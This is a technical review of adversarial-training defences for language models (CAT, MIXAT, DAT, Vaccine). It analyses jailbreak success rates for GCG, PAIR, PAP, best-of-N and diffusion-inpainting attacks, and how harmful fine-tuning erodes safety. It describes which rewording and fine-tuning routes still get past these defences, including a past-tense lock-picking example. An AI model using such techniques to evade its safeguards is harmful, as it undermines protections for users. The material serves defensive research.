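Xhonneux and colleagues reported that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against Zephyr after CAT. The audit reported 42.5% for the CAT version of Zephyr that the team had released.

The judge is an unlikely cause, since both studies used HarmBench's classifier. Both also used the model's chat template, the fixed formatting that marks where the user's message begins and ends. The 4-bit storage is also an unlikely cause, because CAT models were easier to break without it in the audit's comparison, so removing it would not bring the rate down towards 10%.

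PAIR's settings may explain some of the difference. The audit allowed PAIR up to 60 attempts per request, in 20 parallel conversations of three rounds each, and used GPT-4o to score the attempts. An attack that made fewer attempts or used a less capable model would succeed less often.

The difference between the audit's figure and the original study's is most likely due to random variation between runs. Dékány and colleagues ran the PAIR attack three times against the same model with different random seeds, and got success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. The audit's main table lists the highest of these, and the original study's 10% is within the range. A larger run on 240 HarmBench requests gave 20.8%, which is probably the best single estimate for this model.

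If each of the 40 requests had an independent 21.7% chance of success (the average of the three runs), the success rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 19.1 points, so something must have helped or hindered PAIR on many requests at once. Dékány and colleagues suggest that CAT's partial protection stops weak prompts but not strong ones, and that PAIR doesn't produce equally strong prompts every time. PAIR's success rate against the original Zephyr, which almost any prompt could break, stayed between 90% and 97.5% in all three runs.

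The released model's ALO-ASR also varied. The main table again has the highest figure, 70%, and the other two measurements gave 40% and 55%. On the 240 requests, without GCG or the human-written jailbreaks, the ALO-ASR was 56.2%. These figures suggest that an attacker who tries several methods can get this model to comply with somewhat more than half of the requests. Nobody repeated the attacks on the other CAT models in the audit, so their figures could be off by similar amounts in either direction.

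PAIR is also a poor basis for ranking CAT against R2D2. The original study reports PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 60% in its table and 40% in its text, both far above the 10% it reports against CAT. In the audit the order reversed, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for the released CAT model. When Dékány and colleagues then tried 40 harmful requests from XSTest, a different collection, the order reversed again, with 87.5% for R2D2 and 0% for CAT.

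### What 40 requests can show

With 40 requests, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. A sample of this size is enough to establish the large effects. On Mistral-7B, the number of requests on which GCG succeeded fell from 35 to seven, a drop that chance can't plausibly explain.

Smaller differences could be due to chance. PAIR succeeded on 36 requests against the original Mistral-7B and on 31 after CAT. In the case most favourable to CAT, it protected five requests and exposed none that had been safe. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. The original study alone therefore doesn't establish that CAT helped Mistral-7B against PAIR, though the similar drop in the audit makes a benefit more likely.

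A result of zero is also less conclusive than it looks. If an attack has a true success rate p, it fails on all 40 requests with probability $(1-p)^{40}$. This probability is still 5% when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/40}\approx 0.072$$

All three attacks failed on all 40 requests against the CAPO version of Phi-3-mini, but each attack's true success rate on similar requests could still be as high as 7%. The three attacks don't amount to 120 independent tests, because they all start from the same 40 requests.

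Tests of GCG on the released Zephyr model show how much results from small samples can vary. The original study found a success rate of 5%, the audit's three runs gave 5%, 7.5% and 5%, and Zhang and colleagues found 15%. The lowest and highest rates differ by only four requests. GCG rarely worked in any of these tests, but the samples are too small to show that another method with a rate of, say, 2.5% is better.

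These calculations assume that the classifier is always correct. Xhonneux and colleagues rephrased the HarmBench requests politely and sent them without any attack. By the classifier's count, CAT reduced the share of harmful answers from 52.5% to 0% on Zephyr and from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral-7B. But they found several harmful answers that the classifier had marked as safe, so some of the true rates must be higher. Such errors matter most when the measured rate is close to zero, because even one or two can disprove a claim of complete protection.

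A classifier can also mistake safe answers for harmful ones, which inflates the ALO-ASR in particular. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, independently for each attack, a perfectly safe model would have an ALO-ASR of about 7% after seven attacks. That is far too little to explain the 67.5% to 95% measured for CAT models, but it could make comparisons between models with rates near zero less reliable.

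## Why protection carries over to text attacks, and where it stops

CAT trains a model on embedding vectors that match no text, yet GCG, which can only use text, usually fails against the trained model. This is puzzling because GCG's prompts lie outside the region searched in training. The embedding attack slightly shifts the embeddings of the words in a request without adding any, while GCG adds a suffix to the unchanged request. To resist GCG, the model has to generalise from small shifts to added text.

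### The correlation between the two losses

If resistance to embedding attacks carries over to text, models that are more resistant to embedding attacks should also be more resistant to GCG. Xhonneux and colleagues compared the loss on the harmful target after an embedding attack with the loss after GCG, and reported a nearly linear relationship across models (r = 0.99).

The p-value for this figure implies a sample of only about four models. With four points, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.99 runs from about 0.6 to almost 1, so the two losses probably rise together, but how closely is unclear. The correlation also doesn't show why they rise together. For example, both would rise in a model that had simply learned to refuse more often.

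### A linear model of the problem

Fu and Wang give what they call the first theoretical analysis of CAT. They study a much simpler model than a chatbot, doing a much simpler task, so that they can work out its behaviour under attack with algebra.

The task is linear regression from examples in the prompt. Each prompt contains N examples, each pairing an input vector $x_i$ with a number $y_i = w^\top x_i$, followed by a query $x_q$. The hidden vector w changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples to predict $y_q = w^\top x_q$. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns the task from the prompt without any change to its weights.

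The model is a transformer with one attention layer and no nonlinear steps. Before the attention layer, an embedding matrix W turns each input x into Wx. Fu and Wang compare this with a language model's embedding table, which works the same way if tokens are represented as one-hot vectors.

During training, an attacker can shift each embedded example $Wx_i$, but not the query, by a vector of length at most ε to maximize the squared error of the prediction. The test attack instead changes the last M examples before embedding, each by a vector of length at most ρ. These altered examples represent an adversarial suffix. The question is whether training against the embedding shifts lowers the error under the suffix attack.

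The argument has three steps. The worst-case training loss has no closed form, so Fu and Wang replace it with a surrogate, a simpler quantity that is never smaller. They expand the attacked prediction into the ordinary prediction and three terms that contain the shifts, then bound each one separately. If training starts with certain weights at zero, those weights stay at zero and two of the four terms vanish. Writing A for the remaining attention weights and Λ for the covariance matrix of the inputs, this leaves

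$$\tilde L = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,|\hat y_q-y_q|^2+2\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\;\mathbb{E}\,\|A W x_q\|_2^2$$

Here Tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances of the input's entries. The first term is the ordinary error, and the second penalises large attention weights. Ridge regression uses a similar penalty to keep individual data points from affecting a fitted line too strongly.

Next, they solve for the weights that minimise the surrogate. The trained model predicts

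$$\hat y_q=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i^\top\; W^\top\big(W\Gamma\Lambda W^\top+\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\,\epsilon^2 I\big)^{-1}W\Lambda\,x_q$$

where Γ is close to Λ for long prompts. The radius appears only inside the inverse, so a larger ε makes the prediction react less to the examples.

Finally, they bound the error under the suffix attack. Let $\sigma_1,\ldots,\sigma_d$ be the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches vectors in different directions. The bound is

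$$\text{risk}\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

A larger ε increases the denominator and lowers the bound. Fu and Wang conclude that this "clearly explains" why CAT protects against text attacks.

The proof seems to be missing a factor of M. Each of the M altered examples can contribute a shift of length ρ, so the squared effect should grow as M²ρ²/N² instead of Mρ²/N². This correction means long suffixes are more dangerous than the proof implies, but it doesn't change how the bound depends on ε.

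### How much the bound explains

The constant term in the bound is a more serious problem. It equals Tr(Λ), the average squared value of the correct answer. A model that always answered zero would have a risk of half that, because the risk includes a factor of ½. The bound therefore never shows that the trained model does better than that model, however large ε becomes. The proof drops a term that rewards correct predictions, so the remaining terms favour small predictions.

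A one-dimensional case makes this concrete. Suppose that the inputs are single numbers with a variance of 1, that the prompt is long, and that the embedding multiplies each input by s. The trained model's answer to an unaltered prompt is then k times the correct one, with

$$k=\frac{s^2}{s^2+\epsilon^2}$$

When s = 1, training without an attack gives k = 1, and the model answers correctly. Training with ε = 1 gives k = ½. An attacker who alters the examples then moves the answer only half as far, but the model's answer to an unaltered prompt is also half of what it should be.

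The risk under the suffix attack is about $\tfrac12\,[\,(1-k)+0.8\,k\rho M/N\,]^2$. If the attacker shifts a tenth of the examples by one standard deviation each, the risk is 0.003 for the model trained without an attack and 0.15 for the one trained with ε = 1. If the shifts are 20 times as large, adversarial training lowers the risk from 1.27 to 0.84. It helps only when ρM/N is more than about 1.25, which for a tenth of the examples means shifts of more than about 12.5 standard deviations. The bound falls as ε grows in both cases, but the actual risk rises when the shifts are one standard deviation.

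Another difficulty is that the theorem gives the best attention weights for a given embedding matrix W, but W is also trained and can change with ε. In the one-dimensional case, k depends only on the ratio of s to ε, so doubling the embeddings would cancel the effect of doubling the radius. Larger embeddings also always lower the surrogate loss, which equals 2(1 − k) once the attention weights have adjusted, so no finite embedding minimises it. This does not show up in the proof because a term that contains W is treated as a constant.

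The bound can stop falling for the same reason. If W has singular values of 1 and 2, the fraction $\sum_i\sigma_i^4/(\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4)$ is 17 for ε = 0 and 8.5 for ε = 1. If training with ε = 1 also doubles both singular values, the fraction rises back to 16. The effect may be small when training is short. In Fu and Wang's 60-update runs with their variant of CAT, the average singular value changed by less than 2% on every model.

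The linear model also leaves out most of what makes the original question hard. Its inputs can change by any small amount, as embeddings can, whereas text changes one whole token at a time. A shift of length ρ in an input moves its embedding by at most $\sigma_{\max}\rho$. If that is no more than ε, the test attack already lies inside the region covered by training, so protection doesn't have to extend beyond that region. The suffix attack alters examples already in the prompt, while GCG adds new tokens. The linear model also only predicts a number, so it can't produce harmful answers.

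The theory does provide a plausible mechanism. Training against shifted embeddings works like a penalty on how strongly the output reacts to the input, and a model that reacts less to small shifts may also react less to an adversarial suffix. In the linear model, this training also lowers accuracy on benign prompts. Fu and Wang saw something similar when they trained Vicuna with radii from 0 to 0.1. The quality of the CAT models' answers fell quickly as the radius grew.

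### ER-CAT: evening out the embedding matrix

The bound is lowest when the largest singular values of W are not too large and the smallest are not too small. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty to CAT's loss that pulls the singular values of the embedding matrix towards their mean $\bar\sigma$:

$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}}=L_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

If the singular values are 1 and 3, their mean is 2 and the penalty is 2. Changing both values to 2 removes the penalty and, for a small ε, reduces the fraction in the bound from 82 to 2. On the real models, ER-CAT lowered the largest singular value and raised the smallest, but Fu and Wang suspected that the spread had not shrunk enough.

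The table compares the two methods by average success rate over five tries per prompt. The last columns give the win rate, corrected for length. This is the share of ordinary questions on which a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to an older reference model's.

| Model | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, ER-CAT | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
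| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 7.8% | 16.0% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 4.6% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 15.2% | 13.6% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Across six attacks and six models, attacks succeeded less often against ER-CAT than against CAT in 18 of 36 comparisons, more often in 13, and equally often in five. ER-CAT gave better answers than CAT on two models and worse answers on four. Its clearest gain in robustness was on Llama 2, where it did better against every attack and answer quality fell slightly. On Llama 3.1, the win rate fell by 16 points with almost no gain in robustness.

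These results don't isolate the penalty's contribution, because the two methods also weighted the adversarial loss differently, at 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. Training with less weight on refusing attacks should improve ordinary answers and slightly reduce resistance to attacks, as happened on Vicuna and Mistral. The lower weight doesn't explain the gain on Llama 2 as easily. Running CAT with a weight of 0.1 would have separated the effect of the penalty from that of the weight.

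Fu and Wang were surprised that varying β from 0.2 to 1.0 on Vicuna and Qwen2.5 made little difference. They suggest that their optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients and so cancels the change. But AdamW cancels only changes in the size of the whole gradient, not in the relative size of its terms, so their explanation works only if the penalty already dominates the gradient of the embedding layer. Alternatively, the penalty may have little effect on robustness.

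In the same experiment, GCG's success rate on Vicuna was 16.4% with β = 0.5, 30.0% with β = 0.6 and 17.0% with β = 0.8. The theory doesn't predict a peak at β = 0.6, so the peak probably comes from chance differences between training runs. Most of the gaps between CAT and ER-CAT are smaller than this difference of about 13 percentage points.

### What lies outside the ball

Training on the ball of embeddings that the attack searches around a known prompt doesn't guarantee protection against a paraphrase, translation or past-tense version of that prompt, because the ball need not contain them. Every point in the ball around "How do I pick a lock?" has the same number of tokens as the original, each close to the original token in that position. "In the past, how did people get into houses without a key?" is a request for much the same information, but it has more tokens, and hardly any of them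 match the original token in the same position. A translation has even less in common with the original.

A GCG prompt lies outside the ball too, but it still contains the original request word for word. CAT may teach a model to refuse whenever it can recognise the request, despite other interference. This would explain why the audit of earlier defences found that CAT protects well against suffixes but poorly against attacks in which another language model rewrites the request. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly.

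Training with a larger ball does not solve the problem of rewritten prompts. Hu and colleagues trained a CAT version of Llama 3 8B, limiting the number of attack steps but not the radius. GCG then succeeded on 4% of requests, but an attack using rewritten prompts succeeded on 88%. The search follows the gradient towards whatever shift most raises the probability of the harmful answer in the current model, whether or not that shift corresponds to a sentence people would write.

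Two later methods keep the embedding attack but change the prompts it starts from. MIXAT starts from paraphrases, and distributional adversarial training (DAT) starts from prompts that a second model generates to fit a harmful answer.

### MIXAT: balls around rewritten requests

*MIXAT* uses the PAP attack to produce a set R(x) of rewritten versions of each harmful request x, drawing persuasion techniques at random from a list of 40. The embedding attack then searches a ball around a rewritten version:

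$$\mathcal{N}_{\text{MIXAT}}(x)=\{E(x')+\delta\;:\;x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\}$$

For each batch, the program attacks the rewritten requests with probability α and otherwise attacks the originals, as CAT does. Dékány and colleagues set α to 0.5. The models resisted PAP less well at lower values, and at higher values they sometimes became worse at refusing plain harmful requests because they had seen too few of them.

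Dékány and colleagues compared this method with three variants:

- PAP-AT trains on the rewritten requests as ordinary text, without an embedding attack.
- DualAT alternates between rewritten requests without a shift and original requests with one, so it never shifts a rewritten request.
- MIXAT + GCG adds an embedding attack to every example, but 10% of the examples are requests with a GCG suffix. Another 45% are PAP rewrites and 45% are plain requests.

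The table gives success rates on the 40 HarmBench requests used in the audit. The last column is the ALO-ASR over the same seven ways of asking.

| Model and training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | ALO-ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT (retrained) | 25% | 55% | 12.5% | 0% | 67.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, PAP-AT | 2.5% | 15% | 55% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, DualAT | 2.5% | 15% | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
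| Zephyr-7B, MIXAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 5% | 15% |
| Zephyr-7B, MIXAT + GCG | 0% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 30% | 70% | 7.5% | 5% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, PAP-AT | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 40% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B, DualAT | 10% | 25% | 20% | 0% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, MIXAT | 0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B, MIXAT + GCG | 0% | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 15% |

Training only on rewritten text and training only on shifted embeddings leave opposite weaknesses. PAP-AT protects against PAP and PAIR, but GCG still succeeds more than 50% of the time. CAT protects against GCG, but PAIR still has a success rate of 55% or 70%. Neither method gets the ALO-ASR below two thirds, while both methods that combine the two kinds of training bring it below 40%. This is good evidence that a model needs both kinds, though MIXAT also refuses many harmless requests.

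How the two are combined matters less. MIXAT, which shifts the rewritten requests, had a lower ALO-ASR than DualAT, which alternates, by three requests on Zephyr and five on Llama 3. Differences this small could be due to chance, although MIXAT also generally did better than DualAT when Dékány and colleagues tried other values of α.

MIXAT also works on larger models. Its ALO-ASR was 15% on Qwen2.5 14B and 7.5% on Qwen2.5 32B, compared with 92.5% and 82.5% for CAT. PAP-AT gave no overall protection on the 32B model, where its ALO-ASR was 100%.

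The paper summarises its results a little too favourably. The abstract gives an ALO-ASR below 20%, but the standard method had 25% on Llama 3. For Zephyr, the main table gives 15% and the text 12.5%, a difference of one request.

Most of the remaining weakness is to GCG. On Llama 3, GCG's success rate was 22.5% against MIXAT and 7.5% against CAT. MIXAT made fewer updates than CAT, and only half its batches used the original request, to which GCG adds its suffix. Either difference could explain the gap. Including GCG suffixes in MIXAT's training lowered the rate to 2.5%, but that brings back some of the discrete search that CAT was meant to avoid.

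Dékány and colleagues also tested a static version of MIXAT, which computed all the adversarial examples on the original model before training began. Compared with standard MIXAT, the ALO-ASR rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. The fixed attacks gave some protection, but updating them as the model changed roughly halved the number of requests on which an attack succeeded.

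An attacker can still gain by asking repeatedly. Dékány and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt from the MIXAT version of Llama 3 at different temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses words. Raising the temperature hardly changed the average attack success rate, but it increased the chance that at least one of the ten answers was harmful.

### Distributional adversarial training: prompts that fit the answer

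MIXAT's paraphrases come from a fixed list of persuasion techniques, so they cover only some of the ways to word a request. Hu and colleagues start from a more general description of the problem. Suppose that $\tilde q$ is the distribution of natural prompts paired with harmful answers. The goal is a low *population* robust risk, the average worst-case loss over that whole distribution:

$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\tilde q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

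A trainer has only a finite set of prompts, and so minimises the *empirical* risk $R_{\text{emp}}$, the same average over that set. The trainer also can't compute the true maximum, only the loss under the shifts that the search finds, which one can call $R_{\text{found}}$. Hu and colleagues describe the resulting errors in words, but one can also write them as a sum:

$$R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{found}}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{prompts missing from the data}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}}-R_{\text{found}})}_{\text{shifts the search missed}}$$

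A better embedding attack reduces only the second error. Hu and colleagues argue that rewordings still work as attacks because earlier methods concentrated on this error and neglected the first.

Reducing the first error requires many natural prompts that could lead to a given harmful answer. Ordinary language models write from left to right, so they can easily continue a prompt with an answer but can't easily work back from an answer to a prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Hu and colleagues give one such model, LLaDA-8B-Base, a harmful answer and have it fill in the prompt, a procedure known as inpainting.

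For each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set, DAT generates 1,000 prompts and tries each one on the model to be protected. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, scores the answers, and the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour go into the training data, 1,600 in all. DAT then runs CAT on these prompts, with the KL penalty in place of the utility loss.

Two comparisons with GCG support the choice of generator. Inpainted prompts that worked on Llama 3 8B also worked on five other models much more often than GCG prompts did, which suggests that they exploit something the models share. The inpainted prompts were also more varied, with an average similarity of 0.178 on a scale where identical texts score 1.

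### The 2Mε bound

Hu and colleagues also prove that a good generator keeps the risk measured on generated prompts, $R_{\text{diff}}$, close to the population risk. They measure the generator's error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let η be this distance between the real prompts for an answer and the generated ones, averaged over harmful answers. (The paper calls it ε, but it is not the perturbation radius.)

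Assume that the worst-case loss always lies between −M and M. For any single answer, with P for the real prompts and Q for the generated ones, the two average losses differ by at most

$$\Big|\sum_x \ell(x)\,\big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)\Big|\;\le\;M\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|\;=\;2M\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

because total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. Averaging over answers gives

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\eta$$

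which is the paper's 2Mε. With M = 10 and η = 0.1, for instance, the two risks differ by at most 2.

The proof is correct, but its assumptions don't fit the training. The away loss is the log-probability of the harmful answer, which has no lower limit. If training lowers the probability of each token in a 50-token answer to $e^{-10}$, the loss is −500. M must then be at least about 500, and with η = 0.1 the bound allows a gap of 100. Hu and colleagues point out that clipping the loss would enforce a limit, but their own training removed the cut-offs that had kept CAT's losses from falling much further.

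The theorem also assumes that prompts are drawn directly from the generator, while the training method uses only the most effective 16 of 1,000. Even if the generator matched real prompts perfectly, keeping only this top 1.6% would put the training prompts at a distance of about 0.98 from the real ones. The bound would then be 1.97M, which is almost uninformative because two averages between −M and M can never differ by more than 2M.

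The theorem also considers the worst shift in a set Δ, but with no limit on the radius, the worst shift succeeds on almost every request. The theorem doesn't include the number of steps, which is the only thing that keeps the training attack manageable, so the case for DAT depends on its experiments.

### Results of distributional training

Hu and colleagues tested on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public collection. Best-of-N (BoN) makes 1,000 random changes to each request, such as scrambled words and odd capitals. The inpainting attack tries 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model. "Diffusion only" means training on the generated prompts without an embedding attack. The last column is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded. It also counts a direct attack, which samples 1,000 answers to each unaltered request. After any of the training methods listed,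 the direct attack succeeded on at most 4% of requests.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | BoN | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B, MIXAT + GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Llama 3 8B, diffusion only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
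| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 92% | 45% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 92% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MIXAT + GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% |

MIXAT's overall attack success rate (ALO-ASR) depends heavily on which attacks are included. For the version trained with GCG suffixes, its developers measured 15% on Llama 3 and 5% on Qwen2.5 14B. With inpainting among the attacks, the rates are 77% and 75%. Training on one family of rewritten prompts protected the models well against PAP, TAP and PAIR, but gave little protection against prompts from a different source.

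DAT's lead comes almost entirely from the inpainting attack, which uses the same technique that produced DAT's training prompts. The sum of the other four attacks' success rates is an upper limit on the share of requests they could break together. On Llama 3, this limit is 18% for DAT, 17% for CAT and 10% for MIXAT with GCG. On Qwen2.5, it is 8% for DAT, 34% for CAT and 7% for MIXAT. Without inpainting, DAT has no clear advantage over MIXAT on either model.

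PAIR, the other rewriting attack in the table, was also a weak test. It ran one 20-step conversation per request and succeeded on only 30% of requests against the original Llama 3, compared with 67.5% in the audit. Hu and colleagues did not use PAP or TAP.

Results from the diffusion-only model confirm that the embedding attack is still necessary. Training on generated prompts alone cut inpainting's success rate to 23%, but BoN still succeeded on 88% of requests. Adding the embedding attack stopped BoN completely, though inpainting's success rate rose to 32%. PAP-AT had a similar weakness because training on varied text without shifting the embeddings left the model vulnerable to attacks that alter the text in unnatural ways.

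Training on more generated prompts also helps, but their effectiveness matters more than their number. Inpainting's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 54% with one effective prompt per behaviour to 22% with the 16 most effective. When Hu and colleagues instead used the 16 least effective of the 1,000 prompts, the success rate was 61%. They take these results as evidence that DAT comes closer to the true distribution of harmful prompts. But any model should get better at resisting a generator as it trains on more of that generator's successful prompts, whether or not those prompts resemble what people write.

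Hu and colleagues introduce the problem with two examples, translation into less common languages and rephrasing in the past tense, but their experiments include neither. Testing DAT on both kinds of prompts, written by people or by a model unrelated to the one used in training, would show whether it covers natural rewordings in general or mainly those its own generator produces.

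## Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

Harmful fine-tuning changes a model's weights instead of its prompt. It can happen when a company offers fine-tuning as a service and customers upload harmful examples, knowingly or not. It can also happen after a developer releases a model's weights, since anyone can then train the model on any data for as long as they like.

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) perturbs a model's internal vectors during safety training to try to protect it against harmful examples in customers' fine-tuning data. The method resembles CAT and LAT, but its perturbations imitate a change that someone might later make to the weights, whereas CAT's imitate a change to the prompt.

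### Embedding drift

Vaccine grew out of an observation about how harmful fine-tuning changes a model's internal activations. Huang and colleagues first gave Llama 2 7B safety training on harmful requests paired with safe answers, then fine-tuned it on an ordinary task with some harmful examples mixed in. For each request in the safety data, they compared the output of every attention layer before and after this fine-tuning. They call the L2 norm of the difference "embedding drift", though it measures change in hidden-layer activations, not in the token embeddings that CAT shifts.

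The drift and the model's loss on the safety data both grew as the share of harmful examples rose. In one run, the drift began to climb after about 1,000 updates, at roughly the time the model started to give fewer safe answers.

A simplified layer shows where the drift comes from. Suppose that the layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, and that fine-tuning changes W by ΔW. The new output is

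$$(W+\Delta W)\,x = Wx+\Delta W x$$

The drift is the extra term ΔWx, so for any single input, changing the weights has the same effect as adding this vector to the layer's original output. If a model has learned to answer safely when any vector of length up to ρ is added, a weight change that causes a drift shorter than ρ should not remove the safe answer.

The argument fails once the drift exceeds ρ. For example, if x = (1, 2) and one round of fine-tuning adds 0.1 to the first diagonal entry of W and subtracts 0.1 from the second, the drift is (0.1, −0.2), which has length 0.22. If ρ is 0.5, the model is still protected after two such rounds, when the drift has length 0.45, but not after three, when it has length 0.67. Someone who fine-tunes the model can leave the region covered by adversarial training just by continuing to fine-tune, whereas a jailbreak attacker has to search for a prompt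 outside it.

It is also uncertain whether drift causes the loss of safety. Huang and colleagues conjecture that it does, because the two increase together. But both could result from larger changes to the weights, and a large drift in a direction unrelated to refusals might do no harm.

### How Vaccine trains a model

Each update in Vaccine uses two passes through the network:

1. The program draws a batch of harmful requests with safe answers. It runs a forward and a backward pass to find the gradient $g_l$ of the loss with respect to the output of each layer l.
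2. It computes a shift for every layer, pointing in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. It runs the same batch again with the shifts added, and computes the gradient with respect to the weights.
4. It updates the weights and discards the shifts.

The shift for layer l is

$$\epsilon_l=\rho\,\frac{g_l}{\|(g_1,\ldots,g_L)\|_2}$$

This formula comes from a linear approximation, in which small shifts change the loss by about $\sum_l \epsilon_l\cdot g_l$. Among all sets of shifts with a joint length of ρ, this sum is largest when the shifts are parallel to the gradients.

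The radius ρ limits the shifts in all the layers together, whereas CAT's ε limits each token separately. For example, if two layers have gradients of lengths 3 and 4, their joint length is 5. With ρ = 2, the shifts have lengths 1.2 and 1.6, and their joint length is 2. With the same ρ, if the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B all had gradients of equal length, each layer's shift would have a length of only about 0.35.

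Unlike multi-step PGD, Vaccine takes a single gradient step, and it needs no projection because the step has exactly the permitted length. The two later variants described below also take one step. A single step finds the worst shift only if the loss is roughly linear over that distance, so at a large ρ several steps might find a more damaging shift. Vaccine's shift is untargeted, so the training data need not contain harmful answers.

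The direction of the shift matters. With computed shifts at ρ = 2, 49.0% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmful after fine-tuning, and its accuracy on the customer's task was 93.6%. When Huang and colleagues used random noise instead, one noise level gave 56.0% harmful answers and only 73.8% accuracy. Stronger noise reduced harmful answers further but ruined the model's performance on the task.

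### The 2024 results for Vaccine

The main test imitated a fine-tuning service. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples, a mix of film-review sentences labelled favourable or unfavourable, from SST2, and harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of requests with safe and unsafe answers. They then gave the model 500 new harmful requests. The harmful score is the share of its answers that a classifier judged harmful.

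| Share of harmful examples | Harmful score, ordinary safety training | Harmful score, Vaccine | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 94.2% | 95.0% |

Vaccine had a lower harmful score than ordinary safety training in every row. The gap was largest, at 9.8 percentage points, when harmful examples made up 5% of the data, but it was already 6.2 points when the data contained none. The increase from the first row to the last is a better measure of resistance to harmful data, and Vaccine did slightly worse on it, with a rise of 14.2 points compared with 11.4 for ordinary safety training. Vaccine's score held steady up to a 5% share, but beyond that it lost most of its advantage.

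Both models were unsafe even before the customer's fine-tuning, when the Vaccine model had a harmful score of 43.8%. Vaccine therefore slowed the decline of weak safety training in these experiments, which can't establish how well it preserves strong safety training.

More fine-tuning data also weakened the protection. Huang and colleagues kept the share of harmful examples at 5% and increased the dataset from 500 to 2,500 examples. Vaccine's harmful score rose from 41.4% to 55.4%, while the score for ordinary safety training rose from 49.6% to 61.4%.

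In a separate set of runs, raising the radius ρ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.4% to 44.2%, as expected from the argument about drift, but it also lowered task accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%. A developer therefore can't simply choose a radius too large for any attacker to exceed.

### T-Vaccine: shifting only some layers

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Targeted Vaccine* that Vaccine worked better when it shifted only some layers. Shifting only about the first 20 layers of Llama 2 7B gave a harmful score of 14.6% after fine-tuning, compared with 23.75% when all 32 were shifted. The last ten layers also had small gradients on harmful answers, which suggested that layers could be chosen by gradient size without trying every combination.

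Their method, T-Vaccine, measures the length $s_l$ of the gradient at each layer on a batch of harmful requests with harmful answers. It then gives each layer a probability of selection:

$$p_l=\frac{s_l}{\sum_{j}s_j}$$

T-Vaccine selects layers at random with probabilities proportional to their gradient lengths, so three layers with lengths of 6, 3 and 1 would have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At each update, it draws eight layers this way and shifts and trains only those, which also saves memory. It recomputes the probabilities at regular intervals.

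Liu and colleagues compared T-Vaccine with two methods that do not train against bounded shifts in activations:

- RepNoise pushes the model's activations on harmful answers towards random noise, so that later training has little useful structure to build on.
- TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning during its own training, and updates the model so that it would still behave safely after them.

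The table gives harmful scores for Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on 1,000 film-review examples.

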